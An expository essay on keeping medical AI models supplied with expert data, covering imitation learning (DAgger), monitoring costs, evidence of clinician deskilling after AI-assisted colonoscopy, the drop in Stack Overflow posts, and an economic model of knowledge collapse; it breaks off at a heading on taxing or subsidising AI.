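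The formula assumes gradual change, but real changes often come in jumps. It also assumes that the fresh data are unbiased, and labels that merely repeat the model's answer add records without adding precision. The argument for using experts is also weaker for EuroSCORE, because its developers could learn from deaths, which a hospital can count without asking a surgeon's opinion. When the right answer changes over time, a model always needs fresh data, but it needs them from experts only where expert judgement is the best available guide to that answer.

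### Situations that the archive never recorded

A model may need an expert even when the task does not change. For example, if a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver who stays near the middle of the road, the recordings contain almost no views from the edge. When the program strays slightly, the view is unfamiliar, so it makes a larger mistake and strays further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

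1. Record an expert doing the task, and train a model on the recordings.
2. Let the model do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new model and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, developers keep the version that performs best in validation.

The benefit of expert correction depends on how easily the expert can recover from the model's mistakes. Suppose a task has T steps, and a model trained on the archive errs in a share ε of the situations that the expert reached. Its first mistake can come at any step and spoil all the steps that remain, so its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². If ε instead measures errors in the situations the model itself reaches, the extra loss is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can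 add to the total loss if the expert takes over right after it. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the first bound is 10 and the second is 0.1 × u. u is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can approach T if one mistake ruins everything that follows, and the advantage then disappears.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a human expert supplied the steering and the kart could fall off the track. Training on more of the expert's laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly alike and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger and about 1,000 new answers per round, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second game, a model trained on recordings of an expert's play often got Mario stuck against obstacles, because the expert had always jumped from further back. That expert was a planning program, so DAgger needs a source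 of correct answers, but the source doesn't have to be a person.

#### The reply: an archive can be enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenged the belief that learning from an archive must incur the worse bound. It showed that the gap between the model's performance and the expert's can grow in proportion to T if four conditions hold: developers train the model with the logarithmic loss, as they do for report-drafting models; the expert always does the same thing in the same situation; the type of model can reproduce the expert exactly; and the model uses the same set of internal numbers at every step, as language models do.

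In the older argument, training on n demonstrations leaves an error rate of roughly 1/n at each step, so the chance of leaving the expert's path somewhere in a task of T steps is about T/n. Leaving it can lead to up to T errors, so the expected total is about T²/n. Foster and colleagues proved that with the logarithmic loss, the chance of leaving the path anywhere in the task is only about 1/n, which reduces the expected total to about T/n. They also proved that no method can improve on this for every problem of this kind, even if it can query the expert during training.

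In the experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator noticeably worse relative to the expert. But the expert was a neural network, and the imitator had the same design, which guaranteed that it could reproduce the expert. There is no such guarantee for a model that imitates a radiologist, and two radiologists often describe the same film differently. The racing kart probably didn't meet this condition either, since its controller was a simple weighted sum of pixel values.

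*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a model can't reproduce the expert exactly, its error can again grow with the length of the text. Even when a good model of the chosen type exists, word-by-word training may pick one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor of about T, the number of steps. The paper proves that no method that adds up losses step by step can avoid a factor of this order, even if it questions experts during training. An imperfect model therefore weakens the case for relying on an archive, but asking an expert would not necessarily solve the problem.

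The price of an answer also matters. Foster and colleagues counted complete demonstrations, whereas Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted individual answers. By that count, their guarantee is better for asking the expert when the price of a new answer, divided by that of an archived one, is well below R/μ. R is the total at stake in the task and μ corresponds to u. If a whole task is worth 100 points and a mistake loses 2 once the expert takes over, a new answer must cost well under 50 times as much as an archived one. On several simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat archive-only training with half as many answers. Li and Zhang also proposed starting from an archive and then asking about the situations the model reaches, with a guarantee not much worse than that of either source alone. This approach would suit a hospital that already owns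 two million reports.

#### What this means for a radiology department

A model that drafts X-ray reports can stray within a report, because each word it writes depends on the words before it. If it wrongly opens by saying the lungs are unchanged since the last X-ray, it has to continue a report that no radiologist would have begun. Unlike the kart, it can't stray from one X-ray to the next, because an X-ray doesn't depend on what the model wrote about the previous patient.

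A radiologist who corrects that draft is doing something close to step 3 of DAgger. Edited drafts therefore record how to repair this model's typical mistakes, which an archive of dictated reports does not. But DAgger assumes that seeing the model's answer does not change the expert's answer, and this was not true of the mammography readers who followed wrong suggestions.

Systems that recommend treatment resemble the kart more closely, because each dose affects the patient's condition before the system chooses the next one. Such a system could put patients in conditions that a careful doctor would have avoided. The expert then has to know how to rescue a patient from the system's mistake, which is hard to learn from records of treatment that went well.

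### What it costs to notice a small decline

A hospital that doesn't want to wait for complaints has to compare the model with answers it did not influence. Suppose the model's sensitivity for one finding, the share of real cases that it detects, used to be 90% and has fallen to 85%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of real cases needed is

[1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² / 0.05² ≈ 316

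If 1% of films show the finding, radiologists must read about 31,600 films unaided to collect about 316 that show it. That is roughly a sixth of the 180,000 or so studies that the Mayo Clinic, a very large institution, added to its archive each year. One radiologist reading 100 films a day would need 316 working days.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Real cases needed | Unaided readings if 1% of films show the finding | If 0.1% do |
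|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 316 | 31,600 | 316,000 |
| 80% | 86 | 8,600 | 86,000 |
| 70% | 24 | 2,400 | 24,000 |

Large failures are therefore fairly easy to detect, but one hospital would find it almost impossible to confirm small declines in performance on rare findings. The calculation assumes that the original 90% is exact. If the hospital had to estimate that figure from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample would need about 686 real cases. However, the same readings can test many findings at once.

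Laboratory tests can sometimes replace the readers. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* tool describes how 12 US hospitals checked a COVID-19 model against PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material. From 1 January to 18 March 2021, the hospitals collected 5,335 eligible films, but only 258 came from patients who tested positive, short of 316 even with 12 hospitals collecting during a pandemic. A PCR test also shows only whether a patient has the virus, so it can't be used to check whether a written report describes the lungs correctly.

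#### Watching the films instead of the answers

Software can also check incoming X-rays for changes without being given the right answers. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. The average AUC of a model used to detect 14 findings barely changed during the first wave. A program that compared new images and model outputs with older ones detected the change in the data after a delay. Kore and colleagues suggest using this kind of detection to decide when to pay for expert labels.

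This reduces the number of labels needed but still requires many films. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of male patients, the program never detected the change in samples of 500 images. With 4,000 images, it detected the change only when the increase reached 40%. A small provider could take months to collect that many images. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several newer monitors that combine image features, model outputs and scanner data, but only a few reports describe such monitoring in routine operation.

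No program of this kind can detect a change that doesn't affect the films. If a new guideline says that doctors should follow up smaller lung nodules than before, the films will look the same but the correct report will be different, so someone who knows the guideline has to notice the change.

#### Reading the films most likely to matter

Targeted sampling reduces the number of readings by selecting films likely to show the finding. Suppose 5% of films come with a warning sign, such as a recent chest injury, and those films contain 80% of the real cases. If 1% of all films show the finding, 16% of the marked films do. Radiologists would then find 316 real cases in about 1,975 readings instead of 31,600.

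The warning sign must not depend on the model. Films that the model flags are the worst choice for measuring sensitivity, because they include none of the cases it missed. Choosing patients who later had a CT scan can also mislead. Doctors order more scans when a report raises a suspicion, so the sample would contain too few of the model's misses and make the model look better than it is. Even with a suitable sign, the 1,975 readings test the model only on patients who have that sign, so the hospital also needs some random readings to check the model on the rest.

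### A standing reserve of unaided readings

A hospital could permanently reserve a share of its films for radiologists to read before they see the model's draft. A department that handles 180,000 films a year and reserves 5% of them would get 9,000 such readings. If it chose the films all at random, about 90 would show a finding that is present in 1% of films. That would be enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% within a year, but confirming a fall to 85% would take three and a half years.

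If the department instead drew half of the reserve from the marked films in the previous example, the year's total would rise to about 765 cases, and the marked half alone would supply 316 in a little over five months. The random half would still be worth keeping, because nobody can define a warning sign for an unknown disease. When a new disease or device appeared, the department could redirect the reserve to the affected films without finding new readers.

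Developers could also use the same readings to retrain the model if they correct for how the cases were selected. Challen and colleagues warn that a model trained on artificially balanced data tends to over-diagnose rare conditions. A department of this size might be able to teach its model a new finding from a few hundred examples, but a small hospital might see only a handful. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could pool their data to monitor and update their models. The Epic model's results varied between sites, which is a reason for caution, because a pooled average can hide a failure at one site.

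An unaided reading is only one person's judgement, so when it differs from the model's answer, the hospital needs later evidence or a panel to decide which was right. If 5% of the 9,000 reserved films were disputed and three radiologists reread each one, that would add 1,350 readings a year. The panel members must also regularly read films without the model, or they may agree only because its drafts have influenced their judgement.

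This kind of checking remains expensive where no automatic test can replace it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) likewise distinguishes tasks that a program can verify from tasks that need costly human oversight. It calls it crucial to establish how many AI systems one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many errors.

Retired radiologists could settle disputes about familiar diseases for some years. They would be less useful for disputes about a device that came onto the market after they left, or a disease they had never seen. A hospital also can't assemble a panel when it needs one if its radiologists' skill has faded after years of reading nothing unaided.

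The reserve would give the radiologists some practice, though perhaps not much. Split among 60 radiologists, 9,000 readings a year is 150 each, or a day and a half of work at 100 films a day. Those 9,000 readings may be enough to test a model but too few to keep the radiologists competent without one.

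## Whether the supply of experts is shrinking

A reserve of unaided readings is useful only while a hospital has people who can read films well on their own. It could run short of them if practising experts lost their skill or too few newcomers learned the job. In fields such as programming, where model developers collect much of their data from public websites, experts could also publish less of what they know, even if they remained skilled and numerous. The best evidence on these possibilities comes from colonoscopy, entry-level jobs and programming forums, so applying it to radiology takes some care.

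### Practising experts

Training data would get worse in this way if experts did worse on the cases they still handled alone, the decline lasted, and developers trained on the resulting records without correcting them.

Colonoscopy provides the most direct test. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021. After installation, the date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without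 AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before installation, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

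#### What else changed in Poland

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time, and a lot changed during this study. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors could have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors' habits may have changed instead.

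Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no figures for withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. These would have helped test Osmani's explanation, since a rushed doctor would presumably withdraw the camera faster. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

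Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients whose colonoscopies were done with AI, compared with 22.4% of those examined without it in the same months and 28.4% before the software arrived. In randomised trials, such software raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. If only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, one might expect the AI-assisted rate to be at least as high as the old one. A change in patients or workload would lower both rates, as would a general decline in attention that the software only partly made up for, so the figures don't establish the cause. Data from the same months at a centre that never installed the software would have helped a great deal.

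Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses and classed evidence from single before-and-after studies like this one as a signal that needs further testing. That seems right. The Polish result is worth testing in a better experiment, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much skill a profession will lose.

#### Later studies in Norway and Japan

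*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The team measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, while the Polish team had counted adenomas of any size.

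| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps than before and three found more.

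The trial does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group also gained an average of about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from the software. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group that never used AI, although its doctors and measurements were chosen in advance.

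Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while still using AI on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the software. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital that wants fresh expert data, because it would collect unaided readings while its doctors were still using the software daily, as in Poland.

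A Japanese study complicates this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a centre that had put the software in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, unaided detection did not decline, although doctors used AI in the other rooms, and the doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and did not assign patients at random. Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is long enough for the skill doctors normally gain through experience to mask a loss. Even so, a fall of the size seen in Poland would have been hard to miss if it had continued for three years.

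#### A missed polyp leaves no label

If doctors lost skill, training data would contain more errors that are easy to overlook. When a doctor finds a polyp, they usually remove it or take a sample, and a pathologist reports what it was. Developers can use the video and the report as a positive example. If the doctor misses the polyp, there is no sample or report, and that stretch of video is archived as healthy bowel.

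These labels were never complete, because a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas, according to research cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). In the Polish study, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, though the drop could be due to chance. If the drop was real, doctors would have found 74 of every 100 adenomas before the software arrived and about 59 afterwards. The number missed and recorded as healthy bowel would have risen from 26 to about 41.

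The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. The missing labels would therefore mostly be for less dangerous growths. This is reassuring for patients but less so for developers, because detection software is meant to point out small growths that are easy to overlook.

Leaving the software on for every patient would recover some labels, but mainly for polyps it can already detect. To find polyps that both the doctor and the software tend to miss, a hospital would need something like a tandem examination, in which a second colonoscopy follows the first.

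### Newcomers

A shortage of newcomers would reduce the supply of data only if it lasted for years, affected occupations whose records developers use, and left too few experienced people to produce the missing data.

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers by AI in the United States, but they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI is an obvious possible cause, since a model can do many of the simple tasks that employers used to give beginners.

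Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the exposed jobs are desk jobs that people can do from home, and a beginner who rarely sits beside a colleague is harder to train. Employers might therefore have hired fewer beginners even if language models had never appeared. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how easily people can do them remotely. If the gap is just as large where everyone works on site, remote work can't be the main cause.

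Wu reported in September 2026 that graduate unemployment had not spiked. This counts against the idea that AI has shut a whole generation out of work, but it is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a teacher is employed, yet adds no more to the supply of expert programmers than one who found no job.

#### How slowly a shortage would appear

Suppose a profession takes on 100 people a year and each works for 35 years, so that it has 3,500 members. Recruitment then falls by 19% and stays there. (The real gap concerns how many young people are employed, not how many start each year, so this is only a rough translation.)

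| Years after the fall | All members | Members with at least 10 years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 3,310 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 3,120 | 2,310 |
| 35 | 2,835 | 2,025 |

After ten years the profession has lost about 5% of its members, none of them experienced. A developer who needed a few hundred specialists to label difficult cases would not notice the loss. Once experienced people became scarce, training replacements would take at least another ten years. The 2026 employment figures therefore can't show a current shortage of expert data, but they could be an early sign of a future one.

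The calculation also assumes that the people who do get in learn as much as their predecessors did. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, says that AI often makes senior engineers faster but can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with experts. If a senior engineer gives a task to a model instead of a junior colleague, the company saves time, but the junior colleague misses a chance to learn. This is an expert's observation, and the article gives no measurements of how often it happens.

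#### A profession with compulsory apprenticeship

A hospital can't appoint a specialist who never trained, whereas a software company can stop hiring juniors as soon as a model does their work. At the Polish hospital studied by Orzeszko and colleagues, trainees took a theoretical course, watched procedures for a month, and then had to perform at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision. In professions that require this kind of training, AI is more likely to affect what newcomers learn than how many there are.

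What trainees learn seems to matter for a long time. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36% and rarely improved after training ended. They also cite research in which trainees did better under supervisors who were themselves good at detection. A badly taught group could therefore produce poorer records for decades.

Orzeszko and colleagues got encouraging results from a study of six doctors, three of whom had trained with detection software. They examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies done independently and without AI. The doctors who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% against 7.1%), and spent about a minute longer looking. The researchers suggest that the trainees learned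 to inspect the bowel thoroughly from the software's frequent alerts, including false ones.

Although the study covered 6,000 patients, it compared only two groups of three doctors, so the result is less certain than it looks. Suppose that doctors' detection rates normally have a standard deviation of five points, which is plausible given the range among trainees. The averages of two groups of three would then often differ by four points even if the training had no effect, so a gap of about five points is not surprising. The doctors also had different supervisors, and the study did not record how well each had done during training.

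If the benefit is real, it may depend on what the software does. A box on the screen shows trainees where to look, but they still have to decide what is there. A drafted X-ray report also gives them the conclusion, so they can sign it without making the same effort. Results from colonoscopy might therefore overstate the benefit in radiology.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *never-skilling* for never acquiring a skill, as opposed to deskilling, the loss of a skill someone had. It also describes *mis-skilling*, which is learning a faulty skill that looks sound. In an experiment it cites, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. In a survey it cites, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools, but 97.1% had received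 no formal instruction in AI.

Mis-skilling would cause the same problem for developers as long exposure to wrong drafts, because unaided readings would repeat the model's mistakes. However, the survey shows only how common the tools are, not how many trainees have learned anything wrong from them.

### Published work

Programmers have long written expert data for free. On Stack Overflow, a public website, one programmer posts a question, others answer it, and the person who asked can accept the answer that solved the problem. Each exchange with an accepted answer gives an AI developer a realistic question, a human solution and some evidence that the solution worked.

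A fall in posting would harm training data if model developers depended on these exchanges, the missing posts contained something new, and no other source replaced them. This could happen even if no programmer lost skill or a job.

In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) estimated that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16%. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow.

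This design is stronger than the Polish colonoscopy study's because it has comparison groups. It still assumes that all the sites would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT. Some Russian and Chinese programmers presumably found ways to use it, which would make the estimate too low.

A simple count in *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) gives a larger figure. Questions with accepted answers fell by 26%, from 212,775 before ChatGPT's release to 157,187 after it. These posts are the most useful for training, but the count has no comparison group, so it includes any decline that was already under way. Both figures cover the early period after ChatGPT's release. Models have improved greatly since then, and the loss today could be much larger.

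#### Which posts disappeared

The number of posts is an imperfect measure of how much information model developers have lost, because the thousandth question about how to sort a list adds almost nothing to a training set. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites research by Quinn and Gutt in which overall activity on a knowledge-sharing platform fell after ChatGPT's release, but the remaining questions became more complex. It also cites a study by Burtch and colleagues that found fewer questions on Stack Overflow but no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. This may be because people also go to Reddit for company or opinions.

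Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues likewise concluded that ChatGPT replaced Stack Overflow more readily for programming languages on which it had more training data. People thus kept asking one another about subjects on which it had less training data, where AI developers most need new human answers. If that pattern has continued, each post is now more useful for training, even though the site has become smaller.

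Old posts also remain available. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used a copy of Stack Overflow's data that anyone can download from an online archive. But an archive can't cover later changes in the task, such as a programming library released last month, so the decline matters most for those changes.

Some of the new posts may also have been written by models. Stack Overflow banned answers generated by ChatGPT in December 2022, a policy that *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) cites. But moderators can't recognise every such answer, and a programmer may post in good faith a solution that began as a model's suggestion. The number of posts written without a model's help has therefore probably fallen by more than the total.

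#### Whether private chats can replace them

Programmers now privately ask models many of the questions they used to post on public forums, and the company that runs the model may keep these conversations for training, depending on its terms and the user's settings. The conversations have some advantages over forum posts: there are far more of them, they cover current software, and they show where the model fails. If a user pastes in an error message after trying the model's code, the company learns that the code didn't work.

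Private chats record the situations that a model reaches, as DAgger does, but usually no expert then provides a better answer. The user came to the model because they did not have the answer, and if the model can't help, they may give up or solve the problem elsewhere without reporting back. On a forum, another programmer who had met the same bug could reply.

Some users are experts who correct the model. A senior programmer might explain why a suggestion would fail under heavy use and paste in the version that finally worked. These corrections are valuable human data, although the model has influenced them and they belong to a single company. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that the move to private conversations will limit the open data that both people and models can learn from. A leading AI company might thus lose little, while university researchers, smaller developers and students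 lose a great deal.

Radiology differs because its reports were never public. A hospital doesn't lose data when radiologists stop posting online, and its archive can keep growing as long as patients need X-rays.

### Fewer experts or fewer unaided records

Only the Stack Overflow studies counted records usable for training. The colonoscopy studies measured how often doctors found something, and one can estimate missing labels from that rate. The employment figures cover people who may or may not have later produced useful data.

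Drafting software could reduce the supply of unaided records far more than weaker recruitment. Suppose a profession produces a million records a year, all unaided. If recruitment fell by 19%, the profession would produce about 54,000 fewer after ten years, assuming every member produces the same number. If it instead adopted software that drafted 95% of the records, it would lose 950,000 unaided records in the first year, with no change in anyone's job or skill.

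If a hospital reserves some cases for unaided work, the quality of those records depends on whether AI caused the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate. After the AI was installed, the doctors still did about 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If the AI did cause the fall, working unaided nearly half the time was not enough to protect their skill, and reserving 5% of films would be very unlikely to protect a radiologist's. If a heavier workload or different patients caused the fall, a small reserve might still yield good data.

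Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both conditions in a random order. To be useful for planning data collection, such a trial should also vary the share of unaided work (for example, 5%, 20% and 50%) and follow the doctors for longer than three months.

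## Whether markets will pay for enough expert data

A hospital that uses drafting software to read the same number of films with fewer radiologists keeps all the savings in wages. But it bears only a small part of the cost of losing the reports those radiologists would have written without the software. The rest falls on everyone who later trains a model on such records or relies on one. Economists call a cost that falls on others an *externality*. This one went unnoticed while radiologists produced training data as a by-product of patient care, because nobody had to decide to pay for the data.

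Suppose 40 hospitals use the same model, and one of them considers having its staff read 9,000 films a year without the model's help. The extra staff time would cost $10 a film, or $90,000 a year. These readings would keep the model accurate, which is worth $15,000 a year to each hospital and $600,000 to all 40 together. The hospital would lose $75,000 a year by paying alone, so it doesn't set the films aside, even though every hospital would gain if all 40 split the cost at $2,250 each.

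The problem is smaller when the organization that holds the records also benefits from them. Northwestern trained its model on its own reports, so it would bear more of the loss than a hospital that buys a finished product. A developer with many customers could also pay hospitals for unaided readings. Economists have recently built several models of what happens when nobody pays.

### When accurate advice removes the reason to learn

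*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge* applies across a field, such as how a disease usually looks on an X-ray. *Case-specific knowledge* concerns one decision, such as what is unusual about a particular patient. Someone who works hard on a case learns mostly about that case but also adds a little to general knowledge. They gain nothing from adding to general knowledge, so it doesn't affect how hard they work.

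AI enters the model as a source of case-specific advice. With the units chosen to keep the formulas short, three equations describe what follows:

effort: e = [G(X) × g(Y)]^ε

case-specific precision: Y = 1 + e + A

general knowledge in the next period: 1/X′ = 1/(X + ke) + S

X is the precision of general knowledge, A is the precision of the AI's advice, and k measures how well people in a field pool what they learn. G is the chance that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to the truth to be useful, and its slope, g, is how much a little more precision would raise that chance. The product of G and g is the reward for effort, and the elasticity, ε, measures how strongly people respond to that reward.

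Better advice raises Y into a range where the slope is flatter, so extra effort gains less. If advice raises the chance of getting the case right from 68% to 95%, the reward for a little more effort falls by about 89%. The last equation is the moving-target formula used earlier for surgical risk, except that the supply of fresh data, ke, now depends on how hard people work. When they work less, general knowledge falls behind a changing world.

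The table shows where this settles for the illustrative parameters ε = 1, S = 0.1 and k = 100, assuming a decision has value only when both kinds of knowledge are right.

| Precision of AI advice (A) | Case-specific knowledge right | General knowledge right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 73% | 99% | 72% |
| 3 | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 67% | 67% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 23% | 23% |

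Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, moderately accurate AI advice greatly improves long-run welfare, but very accurate advice eventually leaves people worse off than having no AI. This happens even though each person is right to use the advice at the time. Depending on the parameters, long-run welfare can start to fall at any level of accuracy, including the very lowest.

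#### When collapse becomes a trap

In the table, general knowledge declines steadily as advice improves, and it would recover if the advice were withdrawn. If effort is elastic enough, general knowledge can instead fall to zero and stay there.

The threshold is an elasticity of 4. Suppose effort is just enough to maintain a small stock of general knowledge, and the stock then falls to a hundredth of its size. The effort needed to maintain it falls to about 1 in 10,000 of its earlier level, because there is less knowledge to go out of date when the world changes. The reward for effort falls to about a tenth. If the elasticity of effort with respect to reward is 3, effort falls to a thousandth, which is ten times what is needed, so knowledge recovers. If it is 5, effort falls to 1 in 100,000, a tenth of what is needed, and the decline continues.

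Above the threshold, the outcome can depend on how much general knowledge a field starts with. If advice is moderately accurate, a field that starts with plenty keeps most of it, while one that starts with little loses it all. Once advice passes a critical level of accuracy, every field loses its general knowledge regardless of where it started, and the long-run stock drops suddenly instead of shrinking gradually.

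An elasticity of 4 means that effort responds strongly to the reward. A 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third, and halving the reward reduces it by 94%. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity for any profession, and they suggest that minimum years of training make effort less elastic in medicine. Radiologists also have legal and professional reasons to examine films properly. Total collapse therefore looks unlikely in radiology, but the slower decline in the table does not require such a strong response.

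#### What synthetic data would change

In an extension, AI systems also produce new general knowledge at a constant rate, regardless of human effort. General knowledge then never reaches zero, because some arrives even if everybody stops working. In the last row of the table, adding a synthetic supply 1/200 as large as the human supply would be without AI would raise the chance that general knowledge is right from 23% to 67%.

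That result depends on the synthetic data containing information about the current state of the world. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind games and formal proofs, where a program can check the output. In radiology, a drafting model's reports on yesterday's films give no new information about patients for training its successor, so the supply of informative synthetic data could be close to zero.

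### Which assumptions the result needs

In the model, case-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. The paper's example is a doctor who observes a patient's symptoms but can't treat them without understanding the disease. If case-specific knowledge instead delivered a fifth of a decision's value by itself, people would always have some reason to work on their cases, so general knowledge couldn't disappear completely, whatever the elasticity. But the decline depends much less on this assumption. In the last row of the table, decisions would still achieve only 41% of their possible value, compared with 72% without AI.

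A harder objection is that real advice usually combines the two kinds of knowledge. A system that recommends a particular antibiotic has used general knowledge about bacteria, so the patient can recover even if the doctor has forgotten that knowledge. But the system's general knowledge came from past experts and may become outdated.

The baseline model can't represent that danger because it holds the accuracy of the AI's advice fixed while human knowledge decays. A model that imitates experts would get worse as its records aged. This could make the outcome worse, since people would be relying on bad advice. It could also limit the damage, because people who noticed the decline would have a reason to learn again, though tests built from model-influenced records can hide it.

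In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a published reply, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) accept that the externality is credible but not that catastrophe is guaranteed. They object to the fixed division between two kinds of knowledge, the unmeasured elasticity, and the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, though the synthetic-data extension partly relaxes that assumption. They add that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. Those earlier alarms are a good reason to ask for measurements, but they are weak evidence about whether this one is right.

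Their most testable point is that people may put the effort they save to good use elsewhere. A radiologist who spends less time on normal films might study the difficult ones more carefully, and those reports would be more useful for training. Kallel and El Louadi write that the central mechanism would fail if freed effort systematically went into work that adds to shared knowledge. A hospital could check this by recording how long radiologists spend on each type of film before and after it installs the software. It would also need to know whether they read the difficult films unaided.

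#### Withholding accuracy or sharing knowledge

If AI advice can be too accurate, regulators could in theory limit its accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues work out such a policy for cases where effort is highly elastic. It withholds AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, then permanently caps the accuracy of the advice at the level that maximises welfare. Kallel and El Louadi call this politically infeasible. The difficulty is clear in medicine, where a doctor would have to give today's patients deliberately worse advice to benefit future ones.

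Having radiologists first read some films unaided would achieve part of the same aim without that sacrifice, because they would still see the model's answer before finalising the report.

Both papers favour pooling human knowledge more widely, which improves welfare in the model at every level of AI accuracy. Hospitals could do this by sharing reports written without AI help. Once pooling is extensive, though, each further tenfold increase adds only about the same fixed amount to the AI accuracy that a field can tolerate. A national archive would therefore help, but it would not protect a profession that had almost stopped producing new knowledge.

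### Taxing or subsidising AI

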